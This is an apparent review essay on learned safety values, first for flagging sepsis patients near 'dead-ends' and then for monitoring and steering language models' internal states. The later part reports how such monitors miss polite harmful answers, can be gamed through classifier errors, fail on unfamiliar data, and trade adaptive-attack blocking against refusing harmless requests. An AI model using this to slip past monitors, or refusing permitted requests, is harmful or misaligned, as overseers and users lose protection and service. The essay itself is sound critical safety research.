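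The other distortion raises the estimated risk where similar patients had different outcomes. Deaths are rare in the data, so each batch of 62 ordinary records gets two extra records of a patient's last step before death. If stays averaged 12 steps, deaths would be about five times as common in training as in the hospital. A value of 0.25 from the trained network need not mean that one in four such patients would die, even though the theory defines the critics' outputs as probabilities.

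### Flags before death

Fatemi and colleagues judge a state by the median estimate over the 25 treatments, because the best estimate is the most likely to be an extrapolation error. A state gets a red flag if the median death risk is at least 25 per cent and the median chance of recovery is at most 75 per cent. The thresholds for a yellow flag are 15 and 85 per cent. A treatment gets a flag if its own two estimates meet the same thresholds.

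These thresholds are much looser than the definition of a dead-end. Suppose 13 of the 25 treatments carry a 30 per cent risk of death and the other 12 carry none. The median risk is 30 per cent, so the state gets a red flag even though a doctor could choose a treatment with no risk.

The table gives the share of test patients whose state was flagged at a given time before the end of the record, counting only patients whose stays were long enough to include that time.

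| Hours before the end | Non-survivors: red | Survivors: red | Non-survivors: red or yellow | Survivors: red or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 1.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 24.0% | 1.5% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 31.8% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 33.4% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 39.6% | 1.8% |

Survivors rarely have a flag, while the share of non-survivors with one rises steadily. Red flags lasted more than eight hours in 32.6 per cent of non-survivors, compared with 0.5 per cent of survivors. However, 60 per cent of non-survivors had no flag four hours before the end. The thresholds appear to come from histograms of the same test patients, so error rates could be higher for new patients.

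Flags on treatments separate survivors from non-survivors less cleanly. At 24 hours before the end, 12.2 per cent of the treatments given to non-survivors had a red flag, compared with 0.6 per cent for survivors. But there are far more survivors, so if all 2,942 test patients had stayed that long, about 34 flagged treatments would have gone to non-survivors and 16, nearly a third of the total, to survivors.

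### From the average outcome to the worst outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) argue in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an average can hide rare bad outcomes. They train networks to estimate a distribution of outcomes for each treatment, then draw 1,000 samples from it and average the lowest fraction α. This measure is called conditional value at risk. With α = 0.1 it is the mean of the worst 100 samples, and with α = 1 it is the ordinary average. They also add the penalty from conservative Q-learning.

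In theory, the distribution adds nothing to the death probability p, because the death critic's total reward is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so p determines the whole distribution. With α = 0.1, the mean of the worst tenth of outcomes is −1 when p is 10 per cent or more, and −10p below that. Killian and colleagues raise a flag at −0.5, which an exact critic would reach at a death risk of only 5 per cent. Lowering α therefore has much the same effect as lowering the death-risk threshold. Any further gain must come from how the networks learn.

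Killian and colleagues tested both methods on 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same hospital, of whom 836 died. They scored the estimates by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the estimates rank a random non-survivor as more at risk than a random survivor. It was 0.66 for the 2021 method, 0.77 with either the distribution or the penalty added, and 0.79 with both. The 20 per cent improvement they report is the relative increase from 0.66 to 0.79. The penalty had to be weak, at a weight of 0.035, and with weights above 0.2 the new method did worse than the old one.

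Killian and colleagues also report that the new method's warnings came 10 hours earlier on average. But at the thresholds they chose, it also flagged more survivors. The last column of the table is calculated from the numbers of survivors and non-survivors in the test set, where 13.5 per cent of patients died.

| Method | Non-survivors flagged | Survivors flagged | Deaths among flagged patients |
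|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method, yellow thresholds | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| New method, α = 1 | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| New method, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| New method, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 17% |

With α = 1, the new method detects many more of the non-survivors than the old one, and the patients it flags are about as likely to die as those the old method flags. With α = 0.1, it misses only 9 per cent of non-survivors but flags seven in ten survivors, and a flagged patient is only slightly more likely to die than the average patient. Killian and colleagues show that their method detects more non-survivors than the old one at the same false-alarm rate. They do not compare warning times at the same false-alarm rate, so some of the 10 hours may come from flagging patients more readily.

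### What the outcome can confirm

If a patient recovers after a red flag, the flagged state was not a dead-end, but if the patient dies, the flag may still have been wrong, because a different treatment might have saved them. *ICU-Sepsis* notes that after a death it is generally impossible to say which changes in care would have led to survival. A patient who died without a flag may have been saveable until the last few hours, in which case the critic correctly left the earlier states unflagged.

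Wang and Zhang could compare their critic for the Dubins car with a numerical solution. For sepsis there are no equations to solve, and nobody can return a patient to an earlier state and give another dose. The flags clearly help to predict death, but a model that only predicted mortality could produce the same table without showing which treatments to avoid.

### Sicker patients get stronger treatment

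Suppose a hospital treats 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients, and its records do not distinguish the two groups. Doctors can see the difference, and they usually give the severely ill a high dose.

| Patients | Low dose: patients | Low dose: deaths | High dose: patients | High dose: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 90 | 9 (10%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Severely ill | 10 | 6 (60%) | 90 | 36 (40%) |
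| All in the record | 100 | 15 (15%) | 100 | 37 (37%) |

The high dose makes no difference to mildly ill patients and saves one in five severely ill patients. A critic trained on these records nevertheless estimates the risk of death at 37 per cent for the high dose and 15 per cent for the low dose. If all 200 patients received the low dose, 70 would die, compared with 50 if they all received the high dose.

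This is confounding, where a hidden cause (here, the severity of the illness) affects both the treatment and the outcome. It differs from the missing braking record because both doses are well represented in the data, so neither a penalty on unrecorded actions nor in-sample learning helps. Data from ten times as many patients would give the same wrong answer with more confidence. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that standard offline methods assume there is no confounding and give biased estimates when there is.

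Confounding also complicates one of the main findings of the 2021 paper. Fatemi and colleagues aligned the records of 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors at each patient's first flag. The critics' estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before that flag, while doses of fluid and vasopressors rose sharply. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push patients into dead-ends. But doctors may have raised the doses because the patients were getting worse, and the records are not enough to separate the two explanations.

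They also found that the treatments patients received had worse estimates than the fifth-best of the 25, and concluded that better treatments were available. Noise in the estimates could produce part of this gap. If all 25 treatments were equally risky and the estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the fifth-best estimate would still be about 0.045 better than the average.

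Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, measured how large such an effect can be in records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. A policy learned offline for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots appeared to improve on the doctors by 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002). The reward was based on how disabled patients were three months later, which depends heavily on how ill they were on arrival. After Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from the patient's condition before treatment, the improvement fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). Rhee estimates that this correction may remove about a quarter of a real treatment effect, but the improvement fell by three quarters. A standard sensitivity check had suggested that only a very strong hidden cause could explain the original result, but it did not detect the bias because the bias came through the reward.

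The dead-end critics also learn from an outcome that depends on how ill the patient already was. This helps predict who will die, but it can make a treatment look dangerous when sicker patients are more likely to receive it.

A simulator can show how the same patient would have fared under a different treatment, which hospital records cannot. In the sepsis simulator used in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026), a patient may have diabetes, which confounds treatment with prognosis but is missing from the recorded state. Researchers who know which patients have diabetes could run the other treatment and count a critic's false alarms and unsafe approvals. Treatments can also be hidden, and *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) finds, in 500 MIMIC-III stays, that accounting for hidden treatments may change a policy's estimated value.

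### When care stops

Doctors also reduce treatment when a patient or family chooses comfort care over life support. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, cite studies in which between 0 and 84 per cent of intensive-care deaths followed such a decision. The sepsis data they use does not label these decisions, so the records may contain a falling dose followed by death, which makes low doses look dangerous. High doses can look dangerous too, because sicker patients receive more treatment. These biases may not cancel out, because they affect different patients at different times.

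Ren and Liao show how this may affect a policy. They trained two models on MIMIC-III to recommend doses, then raised the lactate level in each test patient's record and left everything else unchanged. Lactate is a blood marker of shock, and guidelines call for more treatment when it is high. One model, which imitates doctors and sees their earlier doses, reduced treatment by about 15 per cent at moderate to high lactate levels. The other, which does not see earlier doses and has a conservative penalty, increased it by about 10 per cent. Although the imitating model failed this test, it did better on the usual measures, matching the recorded doses more closely and having a higher estimated value.

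Ren and Liao attribute the failure to comfort care, but without labels they cannot confirm this. The models also differ in several ways, so the test does not show which difference mattered. Raising lactate alone can produce combinations of measurements that no real patient has.

Fatemi and colleagues count these cases as deaths, because they treat a non-surviving patient's last record as the moment of death even if staff disconnected life support at that point. They published notes for three non-surviving patients, and all three sets mention a possible or planned move to comfort care. They take one patient's notes as confirmation that dead-ends exist, but the notes show that staff or relatives had come to doubt recovery, which doesn't prove that no treatment could have worked. The 2025 study that describes the dose levels excludes patients whose treatment was withdrawn. This removes the confounding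 from withdrawal, but probably also many of the patients closest to a dead-end.

Fatemi and colleagues warn that even red flags "should not be interpreted as mathematical dead-ends with full precision". They want doctors to respond to a flag by urgently examining the patient and reconsidering risky treatments, and never to refuse treatment because of a flag alone. They had not tested the method at another hospital or asked clinicians to review its advice. Killian and colleagues give similar warnings and make no causal claims about treatments. If staff stopped treating patients with red flags, those patients would die, and a critic trained on the new records would appear to confirm the flags.

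## Language models: a safety value over a model's internal states

Researchers can restart a language model from any point in its text and see how the response ends, whereas they cannot return a patient to an earlier hour and try another treatment. Karnik and Bansal (2025) learn a safety value from language model responses in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*. Their method, BRT-Align, is named after the backward reachable tube, the control engineers' term for the states from which a system will enter the failure set.

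### Text generation as a moving system

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers called an internal state. Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always adds the most likely next token, which makes the process deterministic.

| Term | Meaning in BRT-Align |
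|---|---|
| State z | The internal state of the latest token at layer 20 |
| Transition | The model adds its most likely next token |
| Margin h(z) | An offensiveness score for the text so far, between 0 and 1, minus 0.5 |
| Failure set | Texts with a score of 0.5 or more |

The score comes from a separate classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. The layer-20 state is incomplete because the next token also depends on stored results for every earlier token. Two texts with similar layer-20 states can therefore continue differently, just as two cars with the same values for all six variables can move differently on different road surfaces.

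For the dataset, Karnik and Bansal had five open models complete prompts from BeaverTails, a collection covering 14 kinds of harm, and recorded the state and margin after each token. They then trained a network for each model with the recursion

V(z_t) = (1 − γ) h(z_t) + γ max{ h(z_t), V(z_{t+1}) }

where γ = 0.99 and the value at the last token is its margin. Before introducing the recursion, they train the network to predict the final margin from every earlier state. They also test this first stage alone, as a simpler "endpoint" version. Offensive responses are rare, so they count 2 to 32 times as much as the others in training.

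If the margin is −0.4 until the last token raises it to 0.4, discounting makes the exact value negative at every position 69 or more tokens before the end. The critic therefore classifies that part of the response as safe.

### Whose continuation the value describes

The recursion has no minimum over actions, so it gives the value of the model's own most likely continuation, not of the best possible one. Karnik and Bansal define the tube as the states from which every intervention fails, but they compute the value without any intervention. They call a harmful completion "inevitable" once the value crosses zero, but that holds only if the model keeps choosing its most likely token. In a flagged state, the model may usually produce harmful text but could easily recover.

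For text, the best possible value would be nearly useless because a model can stop after any token. Any text that is not yet offensive can stay that way, so the value would give no information beyond the present margin. This changes for a model that acts in the world because, as Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery*, refusing to act is not always safe. They use reinforcement learning to train a guardrail that replaces risky actions with safe ones, and test it in simulated driving and online shopping.

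BRT-Align evaluates only the model's own continuation, so it also avoids the main difficulty of offline training, which is estimating values for unrecorded actions. It therefore needs neither a conservative penalty nor an expectile.

But deployed models often sample tokens according to their probabilities, so checking only the most likely token at each step can miss harmful responses. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested models that never responded harmfully to the test requests when they always chose the most likely token. The estimated probability of a harmful continuation was still 0.211 for one of them, compared with 0.004 for two others. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) therefore defines the value of a partial response as the average harmfulness of its plausible continuations.

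### Detection

Karnik and Bansal report how often each monitor was right about the finished response for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. SAP, an earlier method, encloses the safe internal states within flat boundaries, and RE-Control learns a value for a safety reward.

| Monitor | Offensive responses flagged | Inoffensive responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align, recursion | 98.5% | 75.0% |
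| BRT-Align, endpoint | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| SAP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |

Of the three methods, only BRT-Align separates the two groups. The recursive version misses fewer offensive responses than the endpoint version but raises more false alarms, about one for every four inoffensive responses. Karnik and Bansal attribute this to its tracking the worst moment. The test also favours the endpoint version because it labels each response only by the score of the finished text. If the classifier rates a half-finished sentence as offensive and the complete sentence as harmless, the recursive version correctly flags the worst moment, but the test counts a false alarm.

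Most responses are inoffensive, so these false alarms outnumber the correct flags. On BeaverTails, 14 per cent of Llama 2's responses are offensive. At the error rates in the table, 39 per cent of the responses that the recursive version flags would be offensive, compared with 50 per cent for the endpoint version. Falcon-7B gives offensive responses to 2 per cent of the prompts, so at the same error rates only 7 per cent of the responses that the recursive version flags would be offensive. Karnik and Bansal's F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, look better partly because at least two of the three test sets contain equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive cases.

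### How early the warning comes

The recursive version first flags an offensive response after 7 to 12 tokens on average, depending on the model, and the endpoint version after 10 to 29. These figures are positions counted from the start of the response, so they don't measure how much warning the monitor gives. A flag at token 8 comes 32 tokens before an insult at token 40 but only one token before an insult at token 9. The table therefore doesn't support Karnik and Bansal's statement that the recursive version anticipates harmful text 7 to 10 tokens in advance. They do give examples where the flag precedes the harmful text, such as a story about a footballer in a restaurant that the monitor flagged before a stranger insulted him.

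A monitor can also flag earlier just by flagging more often. The recursive version flags earlier but raises more false alarms, and Karnik and Bansal do not compare the two versions at the same false-alarm rate. *AERIC* (2026), which also monitors internal states, first fixes that rate at 10 per cent of safe cases in its source data. *ForeSight* (2026) makes the earliest prediction of these, using the internal state after the first token to predict whether the finished response will be harmful.

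Training on future outcomes seems to matter. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* reports that internal features that detect a behaviour in existing text predict later behaviour poorly. Probes (small classifiers that read internal states) trained on what the model did next predicted its most likely behaviour with 64 to 91 per cent accuracy.

### Steering

When the value comes too close to zero or exceeds it, BRT-Align changes the internal state. It draws random changes up to a maximum length R, adds each to the state, and keeps the resulting state with the lowest estimated V. The table shows how often this turned an offensive response into an inoffensive one, averaged over five training runs. It then shows the share of offensive responses across all prompts in a single run. The BRT-Align figures are for the recursive version.

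| Model | Repaired by SAP | Repaired by RE-Control | Repaired by BRT-Align | Offensive, no steering | Offensive, BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12% | 33% | 85% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 19% | 48% | 73% | 9.9% | 4.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 22% | 38% | 69% | 7.5% | 3.4% |
| Falcon 7B | 30% | 17% | 54% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 40% | 67% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

BRT-Align repairs more responses than the other two methods on every model, but the last two columns show a smaller drop in the share of offensive responses than those repairs imply. If steering repaired 67 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's offensive responses and changed nothing else, the share would fall from 1.9 to 0.6 per cent, but it fell only to 1.7. The other four models show similar gaps of one or two percentage points. Steering may have made some inoffensive responses offensive, though the two sets of results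 may also be averaged differently over datasets and runs.

Karnik and Bansal measure coherence by how similar the response is to the prompt, with a maximum score of 1. On the prompts that led to offensive responses, BRT-Align scores 0.42 on Ministral, against 0.55 for SAP. The gap is smaller on the other models, and over all prompts steering barely changes coherence. The printed examples show the damage more clearly. One steered response asks how the reader would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm, and another affirms, in sentences that hardly make sense, that the Holocaust happened.

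They also chose R and the threshold for steering using their results on the BeaverTails test set, one of the three sets in the averages, so the steering results are probably somewhat optimistic.

### What the stored responses cover

BeaverTails consists of prompts chosen to provoke harm, so it covers danger much better than ordinary driving logs do, but it provides little information about everyday requests. The other two test sets, RealToxicity and UltraSafety, also contain provocative prompts, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary questions about cooking or tax is unknown. The training text joins prompt and response with a plain line break, whereas chat models normally receive extra formatting, which may produce different internal states.

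Coverage also depends on the classifier, which counts a response as dangerous only if it sounds offensive, so polite but dangerous instructions could pass. UltraSafety contains 3,000 prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, yet the classifier labels only 0.4 to 4 per cent of the responses unsafe. Some of the rest may be refusals, but a classifier for offensive tweets cannot tell a refusal from a polite harmful answer. The same classifier supplies the training margins and scores the steered responses, so steering that exploits its mistakes would look like an improvement in safety. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their experiments leave out other harms, such as misinformation and encouragement of self-harm.

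Steering also creates states that no stored response contains. For Qwen2, R is 100, while the longest recorded layer-20 state has a length of 80. If the program draws changes uniformly from a ball of radius R in more than a thousand dimensions, nearly all of them have a length close to 100 and are almost at right angles to the current state. The altered state is therefore at least about 100 long, and nearly every candidate lies outside the data. The same applies to Falcon, where R is 120 and the longest recorded state is 117.5. BRT-Align chooses the candidate with the lowest estimate, which favours the most optimistic extrapolation. In-sample learning avoids this error. The value is also defined for a model that continues unaltered from the new state, but the program may steer again at the next token.

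### Unfamiliar prompts

Karnik and Bansal trained BRT-Align only on BeaverTails and found that its F1 scores stayed high on RealToxicity and UltraSafety. This tests the method on new prompts but with the same definition of harm.

Other research on internal states gives less reason for confidence. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes to recognise malicious requests. They were over 98 per cent accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from other sources. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also found that such changes in the data remain difficult for both probes and language models used as classifiers. The probes in both papers classify requests rather than forecast responses, but they read the same kind of internal state as BRT-Align does.

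*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) steers a language model using a barrier trained on its internal states. It labels every token's state with the verdict on the whole response, as BRT-Align's endpoint version does, so a harmless opening sentence counts as unsafe if the response later turns harmful. The filter needs no learned dynamics model, because it changes the internal state directly and a formula gives the smallest sufficient change. The paper tests the method on requests and attacks held out from training.

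On 80 kinds of harmful request held out of training, attack methods from the training data succeeded against Qwen2 0.7 per cent of the time, down from 23.9 per cent. An attack method that was not in the training data and adapts to the defended model still succeeded 24.8 per cent of the time, down from 62 per cent. For Gemma-2-9B, the success rate fell from 19.5 per cent to zero for the methods in the training data and from 70 to 53 per cent for the adaptive one.

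A stronger correction blocks more of the adaptive attacks on Qwen2 but also makes the model refuse harmless requests. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Steering strength | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% |
| 0.001 | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% |
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% |
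| 1 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% |

Tran and colleagues use a steering strength of 0.01, which adds few refusals and barely reduces general knowledge. Qwen2's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 24.9 to 13.0 per cent, although they report that steering preserves mathematical ability. The fall was about as large at a strength of 0.001 and with three other steering methods, so part of it may come from something the steering tests share. Their proof covers only the internal states, and it holds only if the learned barrier correctly separates safe text from unsafe text.

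### Setting the false-alarm rate in advance

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) filters the model's tokens instead of altering its internal states. The value is the probability that the text will end safely if the model continues it by sampling, so here a high value is good. The method draws a token from the model, estimates the value of the text with that token added, and accepts the token if the estimate is at least a threshold c. Otherwise it draws again, and if every draw fails, it takes the drawn token with the highest estimate.

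They prove that with exact values, this filter never makes a response less likely to end safely. They also bound the share of safe responses that it interrupts. If the model answers every prompt safely with probability p, the bound is

(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − p) / p)

When p = 0.95, the filter interrupts at most 0.6 per cent of safe responses for c = 0.1 and at most 5.3 per cent for c = 0.5. The bound is low because a response that ends safely rarely passes through a state from which the model would usually fail.

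A learned value can break the bound, so Einbinder and colleagues set c using held-out safe responses from the model itself. In Safe Flow Q-Learning, held-out recordings could not show how a new policy would behave. That problem does not arise here because the false alarms concern the behaviour of the same model that produced the recordings. In tests with Mistral-7B, the share of safe responses interrupted was close to the chosen target, for targets from 5 to 85 per cent. Einbinder and colleagues also report a better balance of safety and helpfulness than with three other steering methods.

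The guarantee applies to prompts like those used for calibration, and it limits false alarms but not how many harmful responses pass the filter. The safety results also depend on a single automatic judge, since the same version of Llama 3.1 labelled the training responses and scored the final ones.
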